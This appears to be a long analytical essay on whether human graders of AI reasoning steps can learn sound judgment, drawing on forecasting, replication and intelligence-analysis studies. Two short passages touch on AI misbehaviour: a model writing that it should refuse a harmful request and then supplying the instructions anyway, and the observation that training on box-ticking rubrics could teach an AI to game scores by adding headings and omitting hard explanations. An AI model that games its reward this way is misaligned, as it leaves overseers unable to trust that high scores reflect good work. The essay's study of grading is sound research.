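The gold questions improve the grader's accuracy by 19 percentage points where the key is nearly always right, as it should be in school mathematics, but by only 4 points where the key is right slightly more than half the time. Each extra point of agreement with the key adds $2k - 1$ points of accuracy, where $k$ is the probability that the key is right, so it adds nothing if the key is right half the time. The grader's record on gold questions looks equally good in every case because it measures only agreement with the key.

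Screening graders by their agreement with an answer key can also remove the better grader. If the key is right 60% of the time, and a grader is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the key's author, the two agree on 54% of cases (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). This grader would almost certainly fail a test that requires 75% agreement. A grader who shares the author's tastes and matches the key 90% of the time would pass easily but be right only 58% of the time.

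This is less likely to happen in mathematics, because a good grader who disagrees with the key can show why. Uesato and colleagues could read the disputed cases and find the errors. In an argument over step 1 of the memo, the senior economist may give convincing reasons for starting with retention, but neither side can prove the other wrong.

Agreement feedback is useful in some ways in open-ended fields. Some disagreements come from a missed sentence or a misread scale, and a short discussion fixes them. Consistent labels also give a reward model a clearer pattern to learn. For some qualities, the agreement of informed people is close to what a developer wants to measure. Goldfarb and colleagues first tried their method on AI answers about the news, where experts judged whether an answer was neutral and its sources were good. If well-informed people of different politics all find an answer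 neutral, no later event could prove them wrong. A recommendation to pay bonuses for ten years is different, because the policy will have effects regardless of what the graders agreed on.

Goldfarb and colleagues seem aware of part of the problem. Their candidates work through both pre-scored and ambiguous cases. The exercises test how thorough and disciplined the candidates' reasoning is, and are "designed not to check whether their answers match ours". This should let through some good graders whom a strict answer key would reject. But someone at the company still has to decide which reasoning counts as thorough, and that standard needs evidence too.

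### Training to a common standard

For decades, employers have used a similar method, called frame-of-reference training, to train managers who assess staff. A trainer describes each level of performance, shows examples, has the managers rate them, and then explains how their ratings differ from an expert's. The aim is for all the managers to share the same idea of what, say, a 4 out of 5 for customer service looks like.

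Researchers usually test this training with performances that experts have already rated, and count managers as more accurate if their ratings are closer to the experts' ratings. The training generally helps by that measure. But such a test cannot show whether the people the experts rated highly went on to do better work, so "accuracy" here again means matching the key.

Graders of AI output can improve in the same way. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven reviewers each judged about 400 cases, received feedback on how their labels compared with a gold standard, and then judged about 400 more. Six of them matched the gold standard more often in the second round, with gains of 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. Their average agreement with it rose from 74.2% to 78.8%, and the gap between the highest and lowest of the six fell from 12.9 points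 to 6.7. The seventh reviewer's agreement fell slightly, to 69.0%, and the researchers left that person out of the final panel.

The feedback probably helped, though the evidence is not strong. With 400 cases a round, luck could easily move one reviewer's score by three points. The two lowest scorers among the six gained the most, but some of that gain would be expected without training, because an unusually bad round tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. There was also no comparison group without feedback. Even if the whole gain is real, it is fairly modest for so much practice, and it measures how well the reviewers learned the gold standard.

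### How closely graders agree

The table shows agreement in several projects. Krippendorff's alpha works much like kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close scores. *ShiJianBench* (2026) tests AI investment advisers.

| Source | What graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | First wrong step in school mathematics | Kappa 0.915 |
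| Uesato and colleagues | Whether the reasoning is sound when the final answer is right | Kappa 0.34 |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Quality of sources in AI news answers, two measures | Alpha 0.83 and 0.69 |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Neutrality of AI news answers | Alpha 0.72 |
| *ShiJianBench* | Logic and realism in investment advice | Weighted kappa 0.75 and 0.71 |

The agreement figures for news and investment advice are respectable, and much higher than the 0.34 for finding subtle flaws in arithmetic. But the procedures work towards agreement before anyone measures it, so the higher figures don't mean that investment advice is easier to judge than arithmetic. For *ShiJianBench*, two graders labelled a pilot set, the team revised the guidelines where the graders disagreed, and the pilots continued until agreement was stable. Goldfarb and colleagues also refined their standards until different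 experts could apply them consistently. This process tends to keep guidelines that people can apply in the same way, and it might remove a useful but subtle question, such as whether the advice would still be good after a market crash.

Graders without shared criteria can differ widely. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on questions from business school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but difficult doctor. To check their automated scoring, they asked three people who had graded such cases before to score the same ten AI answers. Each grader first wrote a checklist of criteria, then counted how many the answer met.

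Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. In one case, the three graders' scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%. All three had approved every question and its model solution, so bad questions don't explain the disagreement. The graders could also read the instructor's solution while grading, which gave them more information than a grader of the memo on teachers would have.

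Part of the disagreement comes from the checklists. They had 10.7 items on average, but two graders' checklists for the same question typically differed by 3.6 items. Someone who lists four broad points will score an answer differently from someone who lists fifteen details, even if they have the same opinion of it. Ten answers are too few to estimate how often scores diverge this much, but the result is still a reason for caution about a single grader's score. If only one grader had scored the answer, the developer would have seen a 0% or 100% and no sign that a colleague would have given the opposite score.

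A shared rubric would probably have brought these scores much closer together, but it would not necessarily have made them better predictions of whether the advice would work. The lens model equation can also be used to calculate how well two graders agree, with the second grader's verdict in place of the true outcome. The second grader's consistency then replaces environmental predictability ($R_e$), so agreement does not depend on how well the cues predict the outcome. If both graders have a consistency of 0.9 and weight the cues in the same way, their verdicts correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, leaving aside anything they both pick up beyond the listed cues.

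In the earlier example, a grader with matching and consistency of 0.9 each had an accuracy of 0.77 on arithmetic and 0.24 on the long-run effects of policy. Two such graders with the same weights would agree at 0.81 on both tasks. A developer who measured only agreement would conclude that they were equally accurate on both.

A shared mistake can raise agreement. Two readers who both favour long explanations, as readers in the forecasting study did, would agree more than two readers without that preference. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct. Low agreement is still a good reason to distrust them, since graders who contradict each other can't all be right.

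### When labelled examples make people worse

In a small study, showing graders cases with the true result attached appeared to backfire, even though it seems like an obvious improvement on an answer key based on opinion. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave AI models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Seven computer science graduate students read the reasoning and predicted whether the model would refuse or help.

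Some of the students could first study 100 examples of reasoning, each labelled with whether the final response was safe. The others got only the instructions. All of them then judged 60 new cases, and the students who had seen the examples did worse.

Interviews afterwards suggested that the students had picked up misleading cues, such as the length of the reasoning and transition words unrelated to safety. They were looking for a pattern in 100 long texts that differed in many ways, and in any sample of that size some features will match the labels by chance. The students also found the work exhausting. One said that studying all the examples properly would have taken 20 hours.

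Seven people in two groups are far too few to show that examples usually do harm, and a couple of weak judges in one group could explain the difference. The task was also unusually hard to do from the text. A model might write that a request was illegal and that it should refuse, then give the instructions anyway. A simple statistical classifier trained on the model's internal activity for the same 100 examples predicted the response better than the students did.

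The students' experience fits the older research on feedback in noisy tasks, where people gained little from outcomes alone and more from an explanation of which cues mattered. The worked examples for *SafeTutors* come with such explanations, but these depend on how well their author knows the cues. The students' labels, by contrast, recorded what the model had actually done, but nobody had told the students what to look for, and 100 examples were not enough for them to work it out.

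## Whether researchers learn which research steps pay off

Scientists seem better placed than most graders to learn which research steps pay off, because they routinely get outcome feedback from experiments. Those results don't depend on anyone's answer key. Whether the feedback comes, and how quickly, depends on the decision.

Suppose an experienced AI researcher grades an AI system's plan for getting chatbots to admit when they don't know an answer. The plan is to change the prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives. This plan is invented, and the times are approximate.

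| Step in the plan | What a researcher later learns | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1. This code counts wrong answers correctly | Whether it passes its tests | Minutes |
| 2. Compare the new prompt with a simpler one on 500 questions | Whether the comparison gave a clear answer | Hours or days |
| 3. The new prompt will halve the number of wrong answers | The measured change | Days or weeks |
| 4. Change the prompt instead of retraining the model | How far the project got, but not how far retraining would have got | Months |
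| 5. Unadmitted ignorance is the problem to work on | Whether other people build on the work | Years |

In mathematics, too, software can confirm in seconds that a proof is correct, but finding out whether the theorem is useful can take decades.

The slower results are also harder to trace to one step. If a project has produced nothing after six months, the cause could be the choice of problem, the approach, a bug or bad luck. And people may hear little about how their own judgments turned out. A doctoral student sees every failed run, while the supervisor who chose the problem hears a summary, and a grader working hourly for an AI developer may hear nothing.

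A researcher who runs one experiment every working day sees over 2,000 results in ten years, while one who starts two projects a year sees 20. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), AI researcher Chris Olah notes that testing an idea often takes months, so people get only a few pieces of feedback a year on their choice of problems. The same person can therefore have well-trained intuition about step 2 and almost none about step 5, which is fractionated expertise within a single job.

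Olah suggests asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, as a quick substitute for trying them. The ratings show how far a researcher agrees with the mentor, whose own judgment developed from results that were just as slow to arrive.

### Scores before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether experts can tell good research ideas from bad ones before anyone carries them out. They used 43 ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. A language model had written 24 of them and researchers the other 19. Experts had scored all 43 from 1 to 10 in an earlier study.

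Each idea then went at random to a researcher with a background in the topic, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, researchers' ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
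| Overall, researchers' ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The first experts had preferred the AI ideas. After the work, those ideas scored slightly lower than the researchers' ideas, though the difference could be due to chance.

A grader also has to tell good ideas from bad ones within each group. The overall scores before and after correlated −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the researchers' ideas. Combining the two gives about 0.02, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.3. So the experts may have had modest skill, but the strong correlation a developer would want is very unlikely. The later scores are also opinions, from four or five reviewers per paper, and disagreement among reviewers lowers any correlation.

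The reviewers' comments help explain the result. One called an idea "pretty hard to predict" and said it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. This reviewer was judging whether the idea would be interesting if it worked, which is easier than judging whether it would work. Another reviewer admired a plan to have native speakers judge the output, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead. Six of the AI ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way, and excluding those ideas did not change the main findings.

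Reviewers also said little about experimental details before the experiments were run, but afterwards they often complained of missing comparisons and unsuitable measures. They could have noticed some of these problems in the plans. One AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist, which a grader could have discovered with a quick search.

### Picking the better of two methods

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question with an objective answer: given descriptions of two methods, which one scores better on a set of standard tests? They recruited 25 NLP researchers, most of whom had published on the topic they judged. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs, and each judgment took about nine minutes.

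The majority vote of the five experts was correct for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as guessing. The pairs were hard, and with only 45 of them, the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The best expert on each topic did better, with 60% correct overall, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their results on the same pairs, so some of their advantage is luck.

Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a leading AI conference. That is only about 6 percentage points above chance, since five people tossing coins would each match their own majority about 69% of the time.

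The descriptions did contain useful cues. Wen and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for searching older papers. The trained model picked the winner in 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the training, it did no better than guessing. In lens model terms, the task was fairly predictable and the experts seem to have given the cues the wrong weights. They often chose the more mathematically complex method when the simpler one was better.

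A researcher who learned three outcomes a year would need 2,000 years to see 6,000. Researchers also read about other people's results, so the real difference is smaller. But papers mostly report methods that worked, and someone who reads a result without predicting it first has no wrong guess to learn from. Collecting cases for a model is much easier. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes how to build a large set of pairs of research ideas with known results from public leaderboards.

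### Where researchers do predict well

Researchers are better at predicting whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that it holds up when the study is repeated with new data. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts of 103 replications in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The forecasters answered a survey, then traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. The final prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the findings, and the average survey answers did so for 66%. Both methods overestimated how many findings would replicate. The prices implied that 63% would, but only 49% did.

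A larger programme called SCORE got similar results, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Of 164 papers, 49% replicated. Mody and colleagues' *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked two ways of collecting human forecasts against 37 of the replications. Markets were typically right 73% of the time and structured group discussions 68%. Three automated methods in the same programme did not consistently predict replication well.

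Forecasting a replication is easier than judging a plan because the forecaster has a first result to look at, including its p-value, which indicates how easily chance alone could produce a result that strong. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced forecasters. In a market on the same claims, the starting prices were based only on the p-values and classified 76% of claims correctly. Marcoci and colleagues report that the figure was 69% after trading. The gap could easily be luck, but trading did not visibly improve on the p-values.

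Unlike a replication, the first test of a new hypothesis has no earlier p-value to guide forecasts. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a project in which 39 researchers forecast 22 new social science results with little evidence of skill, though both numbers are small. Most steps in an AI's research plan resemble these new hypotheses more than replications.

Experts can do well on new results, though. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics to forecast how 15 treatments, which used payment or psychological encouragement, would affect people's effort in a simple task. The average forecast was close to the actual results and beat 96% of individual forecasts. But academic rank, citations, field and experience with similar experiments did not predict accuracy. Experts were also no better than non-experts at ranking the treatments,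 which is the skill a grader needs when choosing between candidate steps. These findings surprised the forecasters.

The results in medicine are worse. In Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman's *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), cancer researchers gave an average probability of 75% that a repeat of a mouse experiment would again find a statistically significant effect. None of the five completed repeats did. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.55, worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. More confident researchers did worse. But because every repeat failed, the study mostly measures optimism, and someone who doubted every result would have scored well without any expertise.

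Clinical researchers were optimistic about their own trials too, but they had some ability to tell which would succeed. According to *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, they gave their trials an average 59.6% chance of achieving the main result, and 43.3% achieved it. Yet in a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful one would have the higher forecast about 77% of the time. Labels from such people would be more useful for ranking steps than for estimating how likely each is to succeed. The investigators also gave their trials a 72.2% chance of closing on time, and 13.4% did. They surely learn when their own trials run late, so receiving feedback is not enough to correct a forecast.

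The studies by Wen, Gordon, Benjamin and their colleagues did not include feedback to the experts on how accurate their earlier predictions had been. Researchers rarely get such feedback in ordinary work either, because few write down a probability before an experiment. The studies therefore measure how well researchers predict without systematic practice, and may underestimate how well they could predict with it.

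### Ideas that nobody tries

Olah estimates that a researcher who puts effort into brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. Someone who wrongly rejects an idea will seldom find out. As a partial remedy, Olah suggests watching for other people to publish an idea you had and comparing the result with what you expected. This works only for ideas that someone else liked enough to pursue.

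Whole fields also lack feedback on the real effects they miss. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that decides which treatments should go on to human trials. Replications show that it recommends many findings that do not hold up, but how often it misses real effects is still unknown.

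Stories about wrong rejections do not settle whether researchers learn which steps pay off. Christian Szegedy, whom Olah quotes, blames most of his research errors on listening to respected mentors' criticism, and says everybody dismissed most of his best ideas at first. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias. Researchers whose mentors talked them out of a hopeless project have no comparable story to tell.

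Some researchers now use records of what scientists did to measure or train AI systems' judgment of research directions. According to *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), recent work has concentrated on predicting measures such as citation counts. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI systems anticipate the papers that a research community goes on to write, and states that a close match does not imply better research. If researchers overlook a good direction, no papers or citations reveal the mistake. A reward model trained on such records would receive agreement feedback on a very large scale and learn what researchers in the field like.

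The 2025 study by Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random, so researchers carried out ideas with low scores as well as high ones. Few organisations could do this routinely, because each idea took 100 hours.

### When AI systems carry out the ideas

AI systems can now try some kinds of idea at a tiny fraction of that cost. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed ideas for two problems, and automated systems wrote the code and ran the experiments. The first problem was to train a small language model faster, with each run lasting 25 minutes. The second was to train a model to solve more mathematics problems. Over ten rounds, each model proposed 800 ideas for the first problem and 500 for the second.

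Seeing earlier results helped the models cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took only 2.1. It also helped them raise accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course. But two of the three models soon stopped improving. When the researchers trained a model on the results by reinforcement learning, its average idea got better but its best idea did not. The model had settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Fast feedback on outcomes can therefore teach a system, and perhaps a person, to prefer safe ideas.

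*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) directly addresses the problem of untried ideas. Six AI models read seven recent NLP papers and proposed 415 small experiments. They set a threshold that each result had to pass, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked their proposals. A separate AI system then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU for each, and completed 412.

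The models' forecasts were more accurate than a guess based on how often experiments pass. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than whichever experiment the model had written down first. Three AI auditors judged which experiment was most valuable. The only objective feedback was whether a number passed its threshold, and even that can mislead. Four of the proposals tested the same hypothesis, and AI reviewers read all four results as support for it, but three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points and the fourth failed because its threshold was 8.

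Human graders could get feedback on experiments like these far faster. A grader would need decades to collect the 770 cases in the earlier example, but one GPU could run them in less than 600 hours at 45 minutes each. The grader could also see how the rejected ones turned out.

By then the grader may know less than the system. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems. The models and experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Much of this skill lies in changing course after a disappointing result, which a grader who judges a single step before it is run cannot do. An expert could easily mark down a step that was better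 than their own idea.

Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problems in advance and deliberately chose ones with quick, easily checked results. The same is true of the two problems that Si, Yang and colleagues used. AI agents can't shorten a five-year clinical trial much by writing its code faster. Even in AI research, a 25-minute run shows whether a method helps a small model, but not whether it will help a large one or whether the question was worth asking. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* points out that researchers have to choose a direction before they have any reliable short-term measure of success. People still seem to make these choices. Kanke cites an assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

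### Grading the chatbot plan

The researcher grading the chatbot plan does not need intuition for step 1, because running the code's tests is enough to check it. Step 2 is the one a scientist can judge best, because scientists learn to recognize a muddled design from years of experiments that gave muddled answers. The developer should ask about the design explicitly, since reviewers of research ideas tend to overlook it.

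Step 3 is a forecast, and the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance on similar questions. If the experiment takes a day, the developer should run it and use the result as the label. If step 3 relies on a published finding, several researchers together can give a moderately useful estimate of whether that finding will hold up.

On steps 4 and 5, the scientist can point out facts that a grader can look up, such as that someone has already tried retraining or that newer chatbots no longer have the problem. Beyond those facts, a positive label mostly means that this scientist would have made the same choice.

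## Strategy and public policy

Scientists can often repeat an experiment if the result is unclear, but executives, intelligence analysts and ministers usually get one attempt at each decision, and they may have changed jobs before the result arrives. The judgments in this table are invented and the times are approximate.

| Judgment | What comes back | Wait | Who hears it | Can it be traced to the judgment? |
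|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying this rival will raise profits | The merged firm's accounts | 3 to 5 years | Whoever runs the firm by then | Rarely |
| Country X will not attack Country Y within six months | Whether it attacked | 6 months | Anyone who follows the news | Yes |
| The bonus will cut teachers' departures by a fifth | The departure rate | 5 years or more | The ministry's statisticians | Only with a comparison group |

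The forecast about an attack offers the best chance to learn, and researchers have found the most skill in forecasts of that kind.

### Learning from a few big decisions

An executive might take part in ten acquisitions in a career, far fewer than the 770 cases the judge in the earlier example needed to learn about one cue. The acquisitions will also differ in industry, size and economic conditions.

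Even twenty identical cases with immediate feedback may not be enough to develop reliable intuition. *Expertise*, a chapter of course notes on corporate decisions, describes a 1991 experiment in which Ball and colleagues had 72 MBA students bid for a company 20 times. In the usual version of this problem, the company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, all values being equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any bid that is at least what the company is worth to them.

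Suppose a student bids $60. The owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less, so the companies that the student gets are worth $30 on average to their owners and $45 to the student. The average loss is $15. For any bid $b$, the average result of an accepted bid is

$$1.5 \times \frac{b}{2} - b = -\frac{b}{4}$$

so the best bid is zero. Only 5 of the 72 students learned this. A third of accepted bids make money, which probably helped to hide the mistake. A student who bid $60 every time would expect about 12 acceptances in 20 rounds, four of them profitable. The problem is designed to be counterintuitive, so it doesn't show that managers never learn from acquisitions. It does show that prompt, clear results can fail to teach people about a decision when luck affects each one.

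Real results also depend on how well people carry out the decision. A sound strategy may succeed only if managers execute it well and the market holds up. If each has a 70% chance, the strategy fails about half the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51). An executive who sees the failure can't easily tell whether the strategy, the execution or the market caused it.

People often feel strongly that they have learned from experience when they have connected the result to the wrong action. Researchers who study organisational learning call this superstitious learning. For example, a firm might have a 50% chance of a good year whatever its strategy, and its managers might change the strategy after every bad year and keep it after every good one. About half of the changes would be followed by a good year, and none by a worse year, because the year before each change was already bad. Keeping the same strategy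 would be followed by a decline about half the time. After 20 years the managers could sincerely believe that changing strategy rescues the firm, though none of their changes had any effect.

Luck also affects whose judgment people trust. If 1,000 managers each make five risky bets with even odds, about 31 will win all five. In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Kahneman said that when choosing leaders, firms favour lucky risk takers, who then use hindsight to convince themselves and others that their gut feeling is wise. A developer that recruits graders by their reputation in business could easily hire some of these people.

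### Where Kahneman and Klein differ

Kahneman and Klein agree on the conditions for reliable intuition, but in the McKinsey interview they disagreed about how far executives' decisions fall short of them. Klein accepted that entering a market, buying a company or investing in research isn't a high-validity decision, but he thought such decisions had enough structure for an executive's intuition to be worth hearing. Kahneman trusted intuition much less when a problem was unique or nearly so. For example, an executive may feel sure that a product has promise without considering whether a rival is already ahead with the same idea.

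They also disagreed about when to consult intuition. Kahneman would postpone it until the facts are in, because a price that someone names early in an acquisition will influence later judgments too much. Klein worried that methods for avoiding errors can interfere with insight. He thought experienced people need their first impression to judge which information matters.

Klein and Kahneman disagreed about checklists, and their disagreement bears on written grading standards. Klein liked checklists for repetitive, predictable work such as preparing an aircraft for take-off. In a complex situation, he said, deciding whether the condition on the checklist applies takes expertise. Kahneman thought checklists were most useful where validity is low. They can't guarantee a correct decision there, but they may prevent overconfidence.

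The interview gives two informed opinions but no data to settle the matter. But even Klein's view gives little support for labeling a step on a first impression. He told executives to treat a gut feeling as one piece of evidence and then examine it deliberately, for instance by imagining how each option could go wrong. On this view, a grader who dislikes step 1 of the memo on teachers should look for a problem, because a negative label would reflect only the feeling if the grader found none.

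Kahneman and Klein both recommend a method Klein calls a premortem. Before a project starts, the team imagines that the project has failed badly, and everyone takes two minutes to write down the reasons. Kahneman expected this to improve most plans slightly and stop few of them. A grader could do the same with step 5, since the exercise requires no knowledge of how the policy turned out. It produces a list of risks but does not show how likely they are.

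### Twenty years of political forecasts

Philip Tetlock published the best-known test of experts on long-term questions in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. From the mid-1980s, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying about the same. The expert gave each outcome a probability, and Tetlock later compared the probabilities with what happened.

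The average expert was about as accurate as someone who gave all three possible outcomes the same probability. The experts did better than undergraduates, but no better than attentive newspaper readers without special training. Simple statistical models were more accurate than any of these groups. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more accurate than those who applied one big theory to everything. Tetlock called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs, after an essay by Isaiah Berlin.

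Kahneman and Klein attribute these results to the environment. They suggest that educated, experienced people consistently failed to beat novices because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. They argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could say how.

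The results don't establish this, because poor feedback would produce the same pattern. Experts who rarely find out how their five-year forecasts turned out will not improve on novices, even when there is something to learn. The statistical models are evidence that there was something to learn, because they could beat the experts only if past events carried some information about later ones. The experts either missed that information or used it inconsistently.

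If the problem is that the world is unpredictable, no amount of training will help graders produce good labels for ten-year policies, but if the problem is feedback, other people's records could help. Tetlock's study can't separate the two explanations, because longer forecasts are both harder to make and slower to resolve. His later long-range study, in which specialists had an advantage on only some subjects, suggests that the explanation also varies by topic.

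Few other records of long-range forecasts are good enough to help. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed past long-range forecasting and noted that forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence. Most of the forecasts also had no simple method to compare them with, so it is hard to tell whether the questions were easy.

### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found a group of intelligence analysts who performed very well, although Shanteau lists intelligence analysts among the professionals who perform poorly despite experience. The study covered almost seven years of reports on the Middle East and Africa by 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit. For internal use, the analysts gave each forecast a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an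 offensive war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. This score can be split into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination} + \text{miscalibration}$$

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happened. Discrimination is high if the events that analysts call likely happen much more often than those they call unlikely. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events given those probabilities happened. The score for the Canadian forecasts was 0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (miscalibration). Dividing discrimination by uncertainty shows that the forecasts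 explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

The analysts were underconfident, which is unusual. Events they judged likely happened more often than they predicted. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, although experience had made no difference among Tetlock's experts.

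In reply, *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) attributes most of the gap to differences in the questions. Of the Canadian forecasts, 59% covered less than six months and 96% less than a year, while Tetlock's experts had done worst on long-term forecasts, often of five years or more. The Canadian questions may also have been easier, since more than half of the forecasts earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01. Weather is similarly much easier to forecast in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, than in St. Louis. The analysts also had to defend their forecasts to managers, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous.

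The time-horizon explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison between different studies. Within the Canadian data, forecasts for more than six months ahead were about as good as shorter ones. But in a later forecasting tournament with similar horizons, the best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts, which suggests that the analysts did well partly because the task allows good forecasts.

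The type of question matters at least as much for graders. Mandel and Barnes found 3,881 judgments in the reports. About 60% were plain forecasts of what would happen, 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), and 25% explained the cause of a past or current event. They scored only the plain forecasts. Even among those with a number attached, about 20% were too vague for the outside experts to say clearly whether they had come true.

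Steps 1 and 4 of the memo on teachers make kinds of claims that the study left out. "The shortage comes mainly from teachers leaving" is an explanation, and "the bonus would cut departures by a fifth" is conditional. The Canadian results are good evidence that a specialist can judge whether a government will still be in office next spring, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the specialist can say what caused a crisis or what would happen if the government changed its policy.

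Most agencies could not repeat this study, because they seldom use numerical probabilities or routinely track outcomes. Analysts do hear about famous failures, but Tetlock and Mellers warn that this teaches a crude lesson, to avoid repeating the last mistake. An agency that missed an attack will issue more warnings, catching more real attacks but also raising more false alarms, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. A grader who gets into trouble for passing one bad step may similarly start failing good ones.

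### Grading an intelligence report

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, the US Congress ordered intelligence agencies to adopt common standards of reasoning. An office now grades reports against them. A developer grading a policy memo does something similar and faces the same difficulty, because it has to judge the reasoning before it knows whether the conclusion is right.

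In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people who apply these standards reach the same verdict. They hired 15 graders who had marked university essays and had at least begun a research degree in the arts or humanities. The graders used a slightly adapted version of the official rubric, with eight criteria such as whether a report considers alternatives and whether it explains its uncertainties. In two hours of training, they discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. Each then graded the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

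The researchers measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that graders give the same scores to the same reports. One grader's scores had a reliability of only 0.37. The average of three graders' scores reached 0.61, and the average of all fifteen reached 0.90. Removing the criterion on visual information raised the reliability of the three-grader average from 0.61 to 0.76.

Some graders complained that the rubric rewarded box-ticking. A report could gain marks for separating its evidence from its assumptions under clear headings, even if it did so badly. One grader said a report could score very well for its clear message without answering the question. Another pointed out that a report received "fair" if it gave a probability without explaining it, but could lose marks if it tried to explain the probability and made a mistake. Training an AI system on such scores could teach it to add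 headings and leave out difficult explanations.

Marcoci and colleagues did not test whether highly rated reports reached correct conclusions, and they leave that for future work. One criterion is called "Makes accurate judgments and assessments", but its grades are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", none of which indicates whether a judgment came true. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that prestigious insiders shaped the agencies' standards and that nobody systematically tested whether the standards work. They suggest that some could make analysis worse.

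### Forecasting what a policy will do

Political forecasts usually concern what will happen, but a policy memo needs a forecast of what difference an action will make. The economist David Bernard calls the first a state forecast and the second an impact forecast in a Manifund funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. For example, "A quarter of new teachers will leave" is a state forecast, while "A bonus will cut departures by a fifth" is an impact forecast because it compares a future with the bonus to one without it.

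Researchers can score forecasts of a policy's impact against randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the policy. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, gathered 126 trials covering 23 million people. Two US "nudge units" ran the trials. These teams help government bodies change people's behaviour with small measures such as a simpler letter or a reminder. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points.

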